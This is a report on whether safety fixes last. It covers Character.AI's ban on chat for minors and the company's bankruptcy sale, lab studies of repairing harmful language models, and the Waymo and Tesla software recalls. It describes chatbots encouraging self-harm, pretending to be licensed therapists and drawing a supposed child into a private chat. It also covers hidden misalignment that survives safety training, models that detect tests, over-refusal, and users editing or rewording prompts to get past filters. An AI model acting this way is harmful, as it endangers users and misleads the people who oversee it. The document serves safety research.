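A second lawsuit, filed in December 2024 on behalf of a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old, alleged that chatbots had given instructions for self-harm and hinted that it was acceptable for one of the children to kill their parents. Days later, Character.AI said it had developed a separate model for teenagers that was less likely to produce sensitive or suggestive content, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

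The company also restricted users' ability to edit a chatbot's replies. Some users could get around the limits on suggestive content by editing a reply to make it look as if the character had already agreed to something.

Character.AI planned to give parents reports in early 2025 on how long their children spent on the platform and which characters they talked to most, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. These reports would probably not have helped the parents in the two lawsuits, who said they hadn't known that their children used Character.AI. A list of characters and hours also wouldn't show parents what the characters wrote.

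Dominic Perella, then interim chief executive, told Axios that Character.AI wanted its platform to be "engaging and safe", and that models for entertainment should be "fun to talk to". This goal makes the company's task harder than OpenAI's in one respect, because villains in stories are supposed to be menacing, and a filter has to separate fiction that teenagers enjoy from fiction that harms them.

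Problems continued after these changes. In June 2025, Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked for an investigation into "therapy bots" on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that falsely claimed to be licensed and to keep conversations confidential. Jones reports that a therapist character tested by the Federation and the US PIRG Education Fund, another consumer group, promised to keep anything the user shared private. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. A disclaimer that the characters are fictional evidently doesn't stop them from making such claims, and a distressed user may believe the character over the disclaimer.

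Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes another test, which appears in the bankruptcy filings. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old and got into a sexual exchange with a character who claimed to be 21. Character.AI's filter blocked one message but didn't end the conversation, and the character then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. This was a single exchange, and it may predate the ban on chat.

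### The end of open-ended chat

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower the limit. A guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives November 25 as the date the restriction began.

Character.AI used its own age-prediction model and outside tools such as Persona to identify minors, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that during the transition, the company judged age partly by the kinds of characters people chose. Teenagers could still read their old chats, generate images within safety limits, and make videos, stories and streams with characters.

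The company called these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That description is fair, since ChatGPT for Teens still lets teenagers chat. In 2026 Character.AI also announced stronger monitoring of conversations, a way for users to block one another, and better access to mental health support for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

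### Why removing chat is stronger than retraining

The teenage model and the ban both depend on recognizing that a user is under 18, so at first they cover the same users. The ban protects them better, because a retrained model still answers whatever a teenager types, and each answer carries some risk. Users spend about two hours a day on the platform, according to company filings cited in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, so even a small risk adds up. Without open-ended chat, teenagers can't get a harmful reply by rewording a prompt, and a new version of the model can't bring the fault back. The ban is also easier to check, because a tester with a teenager's account can see within minutes whether chat is available, but needs hundreds of prompts to test a retrained model.

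A made-up example shows the size of the advantage. Suppose that the company identifies 80% of minors, that the teenage model prevents 65% of the harm to them, and that every minor carries the same risk. The remaining hazard, 1 − (reach × adequacy), is then:

| Fix | Reach | Adequacy | Remaining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teenage model | 80% | 65% | 48% |
| Ban on chat | 80% | 100% | 20% |
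| Ban on chat, with more evasion | 52% | 100% | 48% |

A ban gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age than a tamer chatbot does, and the last row accounts for this. If evasion reduced the ban's reach to 52%, the ban would do no better than the teenage model. It could do worse, because the teenagers who evade it may be the ones most attached to their characters, and they would get the version meant for adults.

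### Where the ban leaks

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, raised similar concerns in an October 2026 court filing. They said that the ban covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it doesn't apply to a feature called Stories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The first gap is hard to measure because there is no good estimate of how many minors use the platform, and so no way to calculate what share of them the ban reaches. The company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. But the states argue that the company lacked adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025 and probably classified many minors as adults.

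The Stories feature leaves a gap in the ban, because it is open even to teenagers whom the company has correctly identified as minors. How much this matters depends on how freely they can steer a story. Picking from a few fixed choices leaves much less room for harm than writing freely. If teenagers can write their own part and a model responds, Stories could bring back much of what the ban removed.

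### The bankruptcy and the states' conditions

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. Colin Adams, the chief executive, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company and that potential investors were worried about litigation. The legal pressure that preceded the ban on chat therefore contributed to the sale, which could undo the ban.

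Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court of nine conditions for any buyer, as Rijo reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). Several would make the company's own fixes mandatory. The buyer would have to restrict minors' open-ended chats, keep crisis safeguards, remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and check ages by something better than a stated birth date. Others covered privacy, including limits on using chats to train models and a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

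The states warned that the restriction on minors "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". Bot Mutiny reports that they had tried to negotiate binding terms with the company before the bankruptcy but "could not reach agreement".

On November 5, the company filed a standard contract for buyers of the app and its other remaining assets. It contained none of the nine conditions and offered the assets "as is", according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Protections could still come from another source, such as the court's order approving the sale.

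The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash. The company was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI selected it. The judge let the bid go forward on the condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

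By late November, 42 attorneys general had objected to the proposed sale. Most of their complaints concerned private chats, but they also argued that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" required by state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). The court had also ordered an independent ombudsman to review the sale, but the ombudsman's role is to advise on consumer privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026). The ombudsman could recommend strict protection for old conversations without addressing whether teenagers may start new ones.

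Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying $20 million for a license to some of the technology, but not the app or users' chats. Both deals need the court's approval. The hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sales around December 31.

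### Whether the ban will survive a new owner

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the buyer as committed to maintaining the platform's "high safety and privacy standards" but doesn't mention the ban on chat for minors. A buyer could replace the ban with a new model for teenagers and still believe it was keeping that commitment, particularly if the model did well in the buyer's own tests.

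The company also says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the buyer. That meets part of the states' demand and may keep known minors off the platform at first. But accounts that Character.AI has wrongly classified as adult would presumably transfer with the rest. Teenagers who lost their accounts could also open new ones, and the new owner's rules would determine what they could do with them.

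The buyer has a financial reason to relax those rules. Character.AI said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the cash in the winning bid equals only about three months of losses. EMARKETER had pointed out that the ban could make it harder for advertisers to reach young users, who have high potential for spending and engagement. But restoring chat for minors would invite the kind of lawsuits and investigations that helped bankrupt the previous owner. A cautious buyer might keep the ban for that reason alone, but could reconsider if the legal pressure eased.

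The safeguards could also weaken without anyone deciding to remove them, because age prediction, filters and the removal of characters all need staff. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the only employee the opening contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. If the people who maintain the age model leave, fewer teenagers could be blocked even if the ban remains in the rules.

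The same contract would not have required the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies, even though the company had told users that it did not sell their personal information for money. Character.AI replies that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the data moves with the app so that people can keep using their accounts. Even if that is right, neither the company's privacy promises to users nor its promise to keep minors out of open-ended chat automatically binds the next owner. The judge could make the ban on minors a condition of the sale, which would give the states a court order to enforce if the new owner dropped the ban.

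## Laboratory tests of repaired models

The effect of a fix is hard to isolate in a public incident because other things usually change at the same time. For example, Common Sense Media's two rounds of ChatGPT tests were weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. In a laboratory, researchers can keep a copy of the faulty model, repair another copy, and send both the same requests. If they also switch off the randomness in how the model picks its words, any difference in the answers comes from the repair.

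Laboratory experiments show that repairs often fix the failure they target and close variants of it. But some repairs make the model refuse many harmless requests, and the harmful behavior can return after further training, in an unusual context, or late in a long conversation.

### Repairing failures that models have shown

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, started from harmful answers that models had actually given, whereas most safety tests start from a list of harmful requests, many of which the model would refuse anyway. They took 27,870 requests from 37 public collections, removed duplicates and unclear cases, and sent the remaining 15,314 to eight open models made by four companies. They used automated judges and their own review to select 50 seriously harmful answers from each model, 400 in all. Most concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and the rest crime, fraud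 and abuse.

The researchers tried four repairs, all based on a technique called activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Comparing the activations when a model refuses with those when it complies gives a "refusal direction". The repair pushes the activations in that direction while the model is answering:

new activations = old activations + (strength × refusal direction)

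The weights stay the same, so a developer can turn the repair off at any time. The simplest method, AST, applies the same adjustment to every request. CAST applies it only when the activations resemble those produced by harmful requests. AdaSteer varies its strength by request, and AlphaSteer uses a calculation that should reduce it to almost zero for harmless requests.

For each failure, the researchers tested the original request and 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, misspellings and translations. They also tested ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its alarming words. A classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges on 92.6% of a sample of 202 answers.

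The first two columns of results are averages for four small models, and the last two are for Llama-4-Scout, a much larger one:

| Repair | Harmful requests refused, small models | Harmless requests not refused, small models | Harmful requests refused, Llama-4-Scout | Harmless requests not refused, Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 94.5% |
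| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | 44.6% | 94.6% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | 79.7% | 74.8% |

Every method made the models refuse far more harmful requests, including reworded versions of the original requests. That is encouraging, because rewording got around several of the commercial fixes described in earlier sections. However, the researchers had trained and tuned the repairs on the same kinds of rewording, though not on the same requests, so an unfamiliar kind might get past the repairs more often.

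Even without a repair, the small models refused 18 to 40% of the harmful requests, although each was a close variant of one the same model had answered. A company that retested a failure with slightly different wording could therefore get a refusal without having fixed anything.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

With AST, the small models refused more harmful requests than with any other method tested, but they also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. Those mistaken refusals matter because most people who ask about weapons or hacking probably have harmless reasons. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 such requests are harmless. At the average rates for the small models, AST would cut the number of harmful requests the model fails to refuse from 35 to 5, but would raise the number of harmless requests it refuses from 15 to 461. With AlphaSteer, the model would fail to refuse 10 harmful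 requests and would refuse 98 harmless ones, which many companies would prefer.

General ability tests can miss this damage. Canesse and colleagues gave the repaired models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 0.07 percentage points, while the share of harmless requests it refused rose by 26.3 points.

The models also refused harmless requests for different reasons. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B rarely refused harmless requests because of alarming words, but it often refused those that had the same structure as a harmful request. The repaired model seems to have responded partly to the form of a request instead of its purpose.

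The benchmark is also limited because it measures refusals rather than harm. An answer that left out the dangerous details and helped with the rest would count as a failure, although OpenAI trains its newer models to answer that way. Any answer to a harmless request counts as a success, even a useless one. AST lowered the small models' exam scores by 6 to 22 points, so some of the answers they still gave were probably worse than before.

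### A learned prefix as a patch

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tested a repair that puts a prefix before the user's message, as a system prompt does. The prefix consists of numbers found by training instead of written instructions. It takes up as much room as 50 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and for a model of about 13 gigabytes, its file is smaller than 5 megabytes. A company could send such a patch to customers who run the model on their own computers.

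Training the prefix requires a safer model to imitate. The researchers first adjusted the prefix until the faulty model's answers resembled the safer model's. They then trained the prefix on pairs of answers to the same request, one from each model, so that the faulty model favored the safer answer. Both stages left the faulty model's own weights unchanged.

They tested the patch on requests that tend to draw toxic language, and generated 25 answers to each. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one toxic answer:

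| Model | Unrepaired | Written instruction to be safe | Learned prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The prefix worked much better than the written instruction, and on two of the models it outperformed the safer model it had learned from. It also worked on a second set of requests not used in training, where the rate for Llama-2-7B fell from 84.2% to 5.8%. A written instruction would probably work better in a commercial chatbot, because the one tested was a single short sentence and the models had no special safety training.

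Arif and colleagues also trained prefixes against gender bias and against compliance with harmful requests, and both kinds brought the faulty models close to the safer ones. In the toxicity test, exam scores hardly changed, but the text became somewhat less fluent. The PatchBench results show that exam scores can stay stable even when refusals of harmless requests increase greatly.

Adding a second repair partly undid the first, which is the most relevant result for a company that keeps fixing its chatbot. The researchers trained a prefix against toxicity on Llama-2-7B, then trained the same prefix against gender bias. The toxic rate rose from 43% to 58%, even though half of the examples in the second round came from the toxicity training. Putting a second prefix next to the first worked worse, with a toxic rate of 83%, and averaging two separately trained prefixes eliminated the benefit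 (100%).

The toxicity prefix started this experiment at 43%, compared with 12.5% in the main test on the same model, so the method's results seem to vary a lot between setups. Still, the rise from 43% to 58% suggests a company should repeat its old tests after each new fix.

In the same experiment, the gender-bias prefix on its own reduced the toxic rate to zero, but it also made the model's text highly repetitive. A harmful-response rate can fall because the model has become safer or because it has stopped writing sensible answers, so testers need to read some of the answers as well as count the harmful ones.

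### How later training weakens a repair

Companies often train a model again after they have made it safer, for example to improve its coding. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how such retraining affects safety. They took models that refused almost every harmful request in a standard test and trained them on 100 harmless examples. The rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while the models' performance on knowledge questions fell much less.

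To find out why, the researchers examined the models layer by layer. After the extra training, the signal for refusing still grew as a harmful request passed through the model, but the signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. The model still contained what it needed to identify a request it should refuse, but this no longer determined the answer. Swapping activations between the safe and weakened models suggested that the choice between refusing and complying was made mainly in the final layer.

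This explanation also fits how easily the researchers could restore safety. Training on a few safety examples was enough, and starting the answer with a standard refusal phrase halved the harmful-response rate without any training. Chatbot companies can reduce the risk by adding safety examples to each round of training and testing the model again before release. The risk is greater when other businesses fine-tune a model for their own products, because they may not know that harmless training data can weaken its safeguards.

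It is hard to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, though doing so might seem more reliable than teaching it to refuse. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used several methods to make models forget selected material. With one method, the model Yi-6B's accuracy on that material fell from 78.9% to between 66 and 71%, depending on the settings. One more training pass through the same material raised it to about 77%. Some of this gain could be new learning, since the training repeated the material. But training on unrelated data also restored some of the performance, though more slowly, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model.

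*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information even without retraining, when researchers reworded or translated the question.

Removing knowledge from a model may last longer if it is done earlier in training. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model was substantially harder to teach a subject later if that subject had been suppressed during the first stage of training than if it had been filtered out of the training data or removed afterwards. The method can't quickly fix a chatbot already in use, because the company would have to train a new model almost from the beginning.

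### Suppressing a behavior without removing its cause

In 2025, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure computer code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this spread of bad behavior beyond the training subject emergent misalignment. It is useful for testing repairs because the researchers know what caused the behavior.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on unrelated but correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects and had done less to stop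 the model from writing insecure code. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully fallen back to their earlier levels even after longer repair training.

The OpenAI researchers also found a pattern of activations associated with villainous characters. It became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Researchers could use internal signals like this to detect a problem before it shows up in answers, at least if they already know which pattern to look for.

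Changing a model's internal features may offer a way to repair it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, changed single internal features in four open models and brought the misaligned ones back to near their normal rates of misaligned behavior. This comes closer to treating the cause than training on good answers does, but a normal rate on one test doesn't show that the behavior is gone in every context.

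A repair can also look more durable than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained an open model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Only 40 safe examples seemed to undo the first round of risky training, and the second round had little effect. The researchers noticed that the safe answers in their training data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round brought the bad behavior back, so the apparent protection had come largely from the difference in length.

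*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a repaired model can have a hidden fault. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled computer code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the code-like format.

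A rate of 0.41% is low, and the corrective training clearly did most of what it was supposed to do. The problem was far worse when the researchers mixed good and bad examples instead of training on the good ones afterwards. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o passed the standard test, giving misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but gave them 22.3% of the time in the code-like format. A company whose training data contained a few bad examples could get the same false reassurance from the standard test, and it wouldn't know which other format to test unless it had found those examples.

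Similar results go back at least to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the hidden behavior survived several kinds of safety training. The newer experiments are more worrying in one way, because the model learned the trigger from its training data without anyone planting it there.

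### Long conversations

The repair tests described so far mostly used single requests, but people often talk to chatbots for hours. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, the September 2026 experiment introduced in the first section, shows how much conversation length could matter. It tested three open models, with a second copy of each playing a user who kept pursuing the harmful goal.

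| Model | Subject | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Four of the six combinations started with a safe rate of 100%, but by the 51st reply their rates had fallen to between 22 and 44%. Most of the decline happened within six replies, so even a short conversation would be a much better test than a single question.

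In one comparison, the model's replies kept getting worse as the conversation went on, even though the classifier that graded them judged more of the simulated user's messages safe, so the user was not simply becoming more aggressive. This fits the suggestion that a model builds on its earlier concessions, although a classifier can judge a message safe when the user is still pursuing the same goal.

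The figures come from thousands of conversations, but a single classifier rated them all, and it may have become more likely to label a reply unsafe as the surrounding conversation grew more hostile. The researchers also didn't repair any of the models, so the experiment didn't test whether a repair would fade in the same way. OpenAI's claim of over 95% reliability in long conversations is more relevant to ChatGPT, but outsiders can't check it as directly.

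### From small open models to commercial chatbots

Researchers use open models because they can inspect the activations, change the weights and run the same version years later. Outsiders can't do most of this with ChatGPT or Grok. The results in this section are therefore better evidence of how repairs can fail than of how often repairs to commercial chatbots fail.

Choosing a method for one open model based on its results on others is risky, as the tests on Llama-4-Scout show. On average across the small models, AlphaSteer was the best method at preserving answers to harmless requests and AST was by far the worst. On the larger Llama-4-Scout, AlphaSteer was the worst of the four methods and AST was almost the best.

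Commercial chatbots also have protections that these experiments leave out. A filter might catch a harmful answer that a repaired model still gives, and a company can end a conversation that has gone wrong. But a company also has to fix many faults at once. Canesse and colleagues point out that these repairs could interfere with one another, which their tests of separate failures were not designed to measure. Some commercial models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

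The evidence on hidden faults applies more directly to commercial chatbots, because both OpenAI and Dubiński and colleagues experimented on GPT-4o. Anthropic found something similar in 2025 using a more realistic training process. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training eliminated the misbehavior in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

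But even closely related commercial models can react differently to the same training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. When a later question had a similar educational framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%.

A commercial model can also improve on one kind of input while getting worse on another. In the comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 described in the first section, Ford and colleagues found that text-only attacks succeeded 4 percentage points less often against GPT-5, but attacks that combined text with images succeeded 18 points more often.

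## Software recalls of Waymo and Tesla vehicles

A car company can fix its software remotely, much as a chatbot company does. In the United States, though, an update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall, and the company has to file a public report on it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, filed one in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Tesla filed one in December 2023 because drivers could too easily misuse Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Both updates reached nearly every affected car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, later opened inquiries into whether both fixes were adequate.

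### How the school-bus fault arose

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and must wait until the bus moves again. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep cars from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past to clear the road.

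The features themselves were older and had not caused this behavior before. OpenAI blamed a similar interaction of changes for ChatGPT's flattery.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The new software reached all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles and involved no further repairs, because all of them already had the update.

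### The cameras on Austin's buses

Waymo plays no part in counting how often its cars illegally pass Austin school buses. The Austin school district put cameras on all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. When a car passes a stopped bus, the system sends the footage to a contractor, whose staff discard doubtful cases. District police review the rest and mail a citation to the car's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

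Austin ISD searched video footage for Waymo's cars only after a widely reported case in Atlanta. Its bus drivers had not reported any violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed 19 between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14.

Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. In its November 20 reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after that letter. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

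The five violations are weak evidence that the update wasn't working, although the district took them as proof. All five happened by November 14, three days before the rollout ended, so some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The five violations do show that Waymo reassured the district too early. The 20th violation, on December 1, is better evidence that the fix wasn't working, because every affected car had the update by then.

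In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars, according to School Transportation News. Cameras then recorded violations on December 11, 12 and 19 and January 12, which brought the total to 24 (Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*). Another followed on January 14. Education Week (2026) reported only 23 violations as of late January, probably because reviewing footage takes time. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by March 9. A camera recorded another violation on March 25.

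### Violations per school week

The dates can be used to calculate a weekly rate before, during and after the rollout. The table is based on the assumption that schools closed for one week at Thanksgiving and two at Christmas, with no adjustment for single holidays.

| Period | School weeks | Violations | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 – November 5, before the update | 11.4 | 14 | 1.2 |
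| November 6–14, during the rollout | 1.4 | 5 | 3.6 |
| November 17 – December 19, after the rollout | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| January 5 – March 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.2 |

Violations fell by about two-thirds, from 19 in roughly the first 13 school weeks to six in the next 13. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.5% of the time, so something probably improved.

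It is less clear that the November update caused the drop. In the four school weeks after the rollout, the rate was only slightly lower than before, and most of the drop came after Christmas. Waymo may have made further changes using what it learned from the district's buses in December. But the numbers are so small that the update could also have worked right away and December could have been an unlucky month.

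Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. If so, the rest of the spring and the first months of the new school year went much better than the previous autumn. Only Waymo has made this claim so far, though the district's records could confirm it.

### What the missing mileage could change

A weekly count doesn't show how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. The more useful measure would be

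violation rate = violations ÷ encounters with stopped school buses

Suppose, using invented encounter counts, that the cars met stopped buses 2,000 times in the first 13 weeks and 4,000 times in the next 13 because Waymo was expanding. The rate of failures to stop would have fallen from 9.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 encounters, a much bigger improvement than the weekly count suggests. If encounters had instead dropped to 600 because Waymo routed its cars along other streets at school hours, the rate would have been 10 per 1,000, and the cars would have been no better at stopping. Total mileage would help a little, but it includes irrelevant miles, such as those driven at midnight, so Waymo would need to publish the number of encounters.

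The same gap makes it hard to check Waymo's main defense. The company believes the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). People often break this law. NewsNation reports that the district mailed more than 6,000 citations that autumn, of which Waymo's 19 were about 0.3%. But if Waymo's cars made up less than 0.3% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they did worse than the average driver. Waymo's safety board reviewed data on human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall filing doesn't include those data.

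Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told the Texas Tribune that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a bit unfair, since a company with many cars will collect more tickets than a person with one. But he has a point about responsibility, because Waymo's cars run the same software and a ticket for one was a warning about all of them.

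### One update and several causes

Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had fixed. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the first 19 violations there had another cause. Education Week reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the faulty release can't have caused any that happened before August 20.

If the update had completely removed the fault and done nothing else, seven violations would have remained every 13 weeks. The district counted six in the 13 school weeks after the rollout. These counts are consistent with a repair that fully fixed the fault, which accounted for only about 63% of the violations (12 of 19). They are too small to rule out other explanations, such as that the repair partly failed and later changes made up for it.

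The violation on January 12 shows how the harm could return even with sound software. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. Five passenger cars also passed the bus.

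In a test of the software alone, the car's stop would have counted as a success. But the children boarding the bus faced the same danger as before, so the incident counts as a recurrence if Waymo promised that its cars would stop passing school buses. To prevent such incidents, Waymo would have to change how it trains its remote assistants, or perhaps stop letting them overrule a car that has stopped for a bus.

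### The federal inquiries

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation it had opened in October 2025 and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. In a recall query, the agency examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate and why incidents continued. The query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

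NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, which seems to suggest that the fix made no difference or made things worse. In Austin, however, 19 of the 26 known violations came before that date, so NHTSA evidently counted a different set of incidents. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from Austin and keeps confidential both the number of incidents Waymo reported and the total.

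The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's evaluation stayed open for almost a year afterward. Most incidents could therefore come after the fix even if the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. To show whether the fix worked, NHTSA would have to publish the dates of the incidents and some measure of how much the cars drove near school buses.

Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" and will answer the regulator's questions. It also wants to discuss how recall rules should apply to driverless software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The NTSB's separate investigation, which began in January, also remains open. The board added the March 25 violation to it (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

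Neither inquiry has settled whether Waymo should have kept its cars away from the buses in the meantime. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when its software is proven to break traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. In a later case, Waymo limited freeway driving while it developed a fix for cars at risk of entering closed freeway construction zones, according to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice. Pausing service during school hours would have taken Waymo's cars off the road at some of its busiest times, but it would have protected the students whether or not the update worked.

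### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and keeps its distance from other cars, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA investigated it for more than two years and reviewed roughly 1,000 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all its models with any version of Autopilot, about 2 million cars, and conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

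The remedy was a remote update that changed how the car warned and monitored drivers. It added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer (the steering feature), used it away from controlled-access highways, or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer, according to Teslarati.

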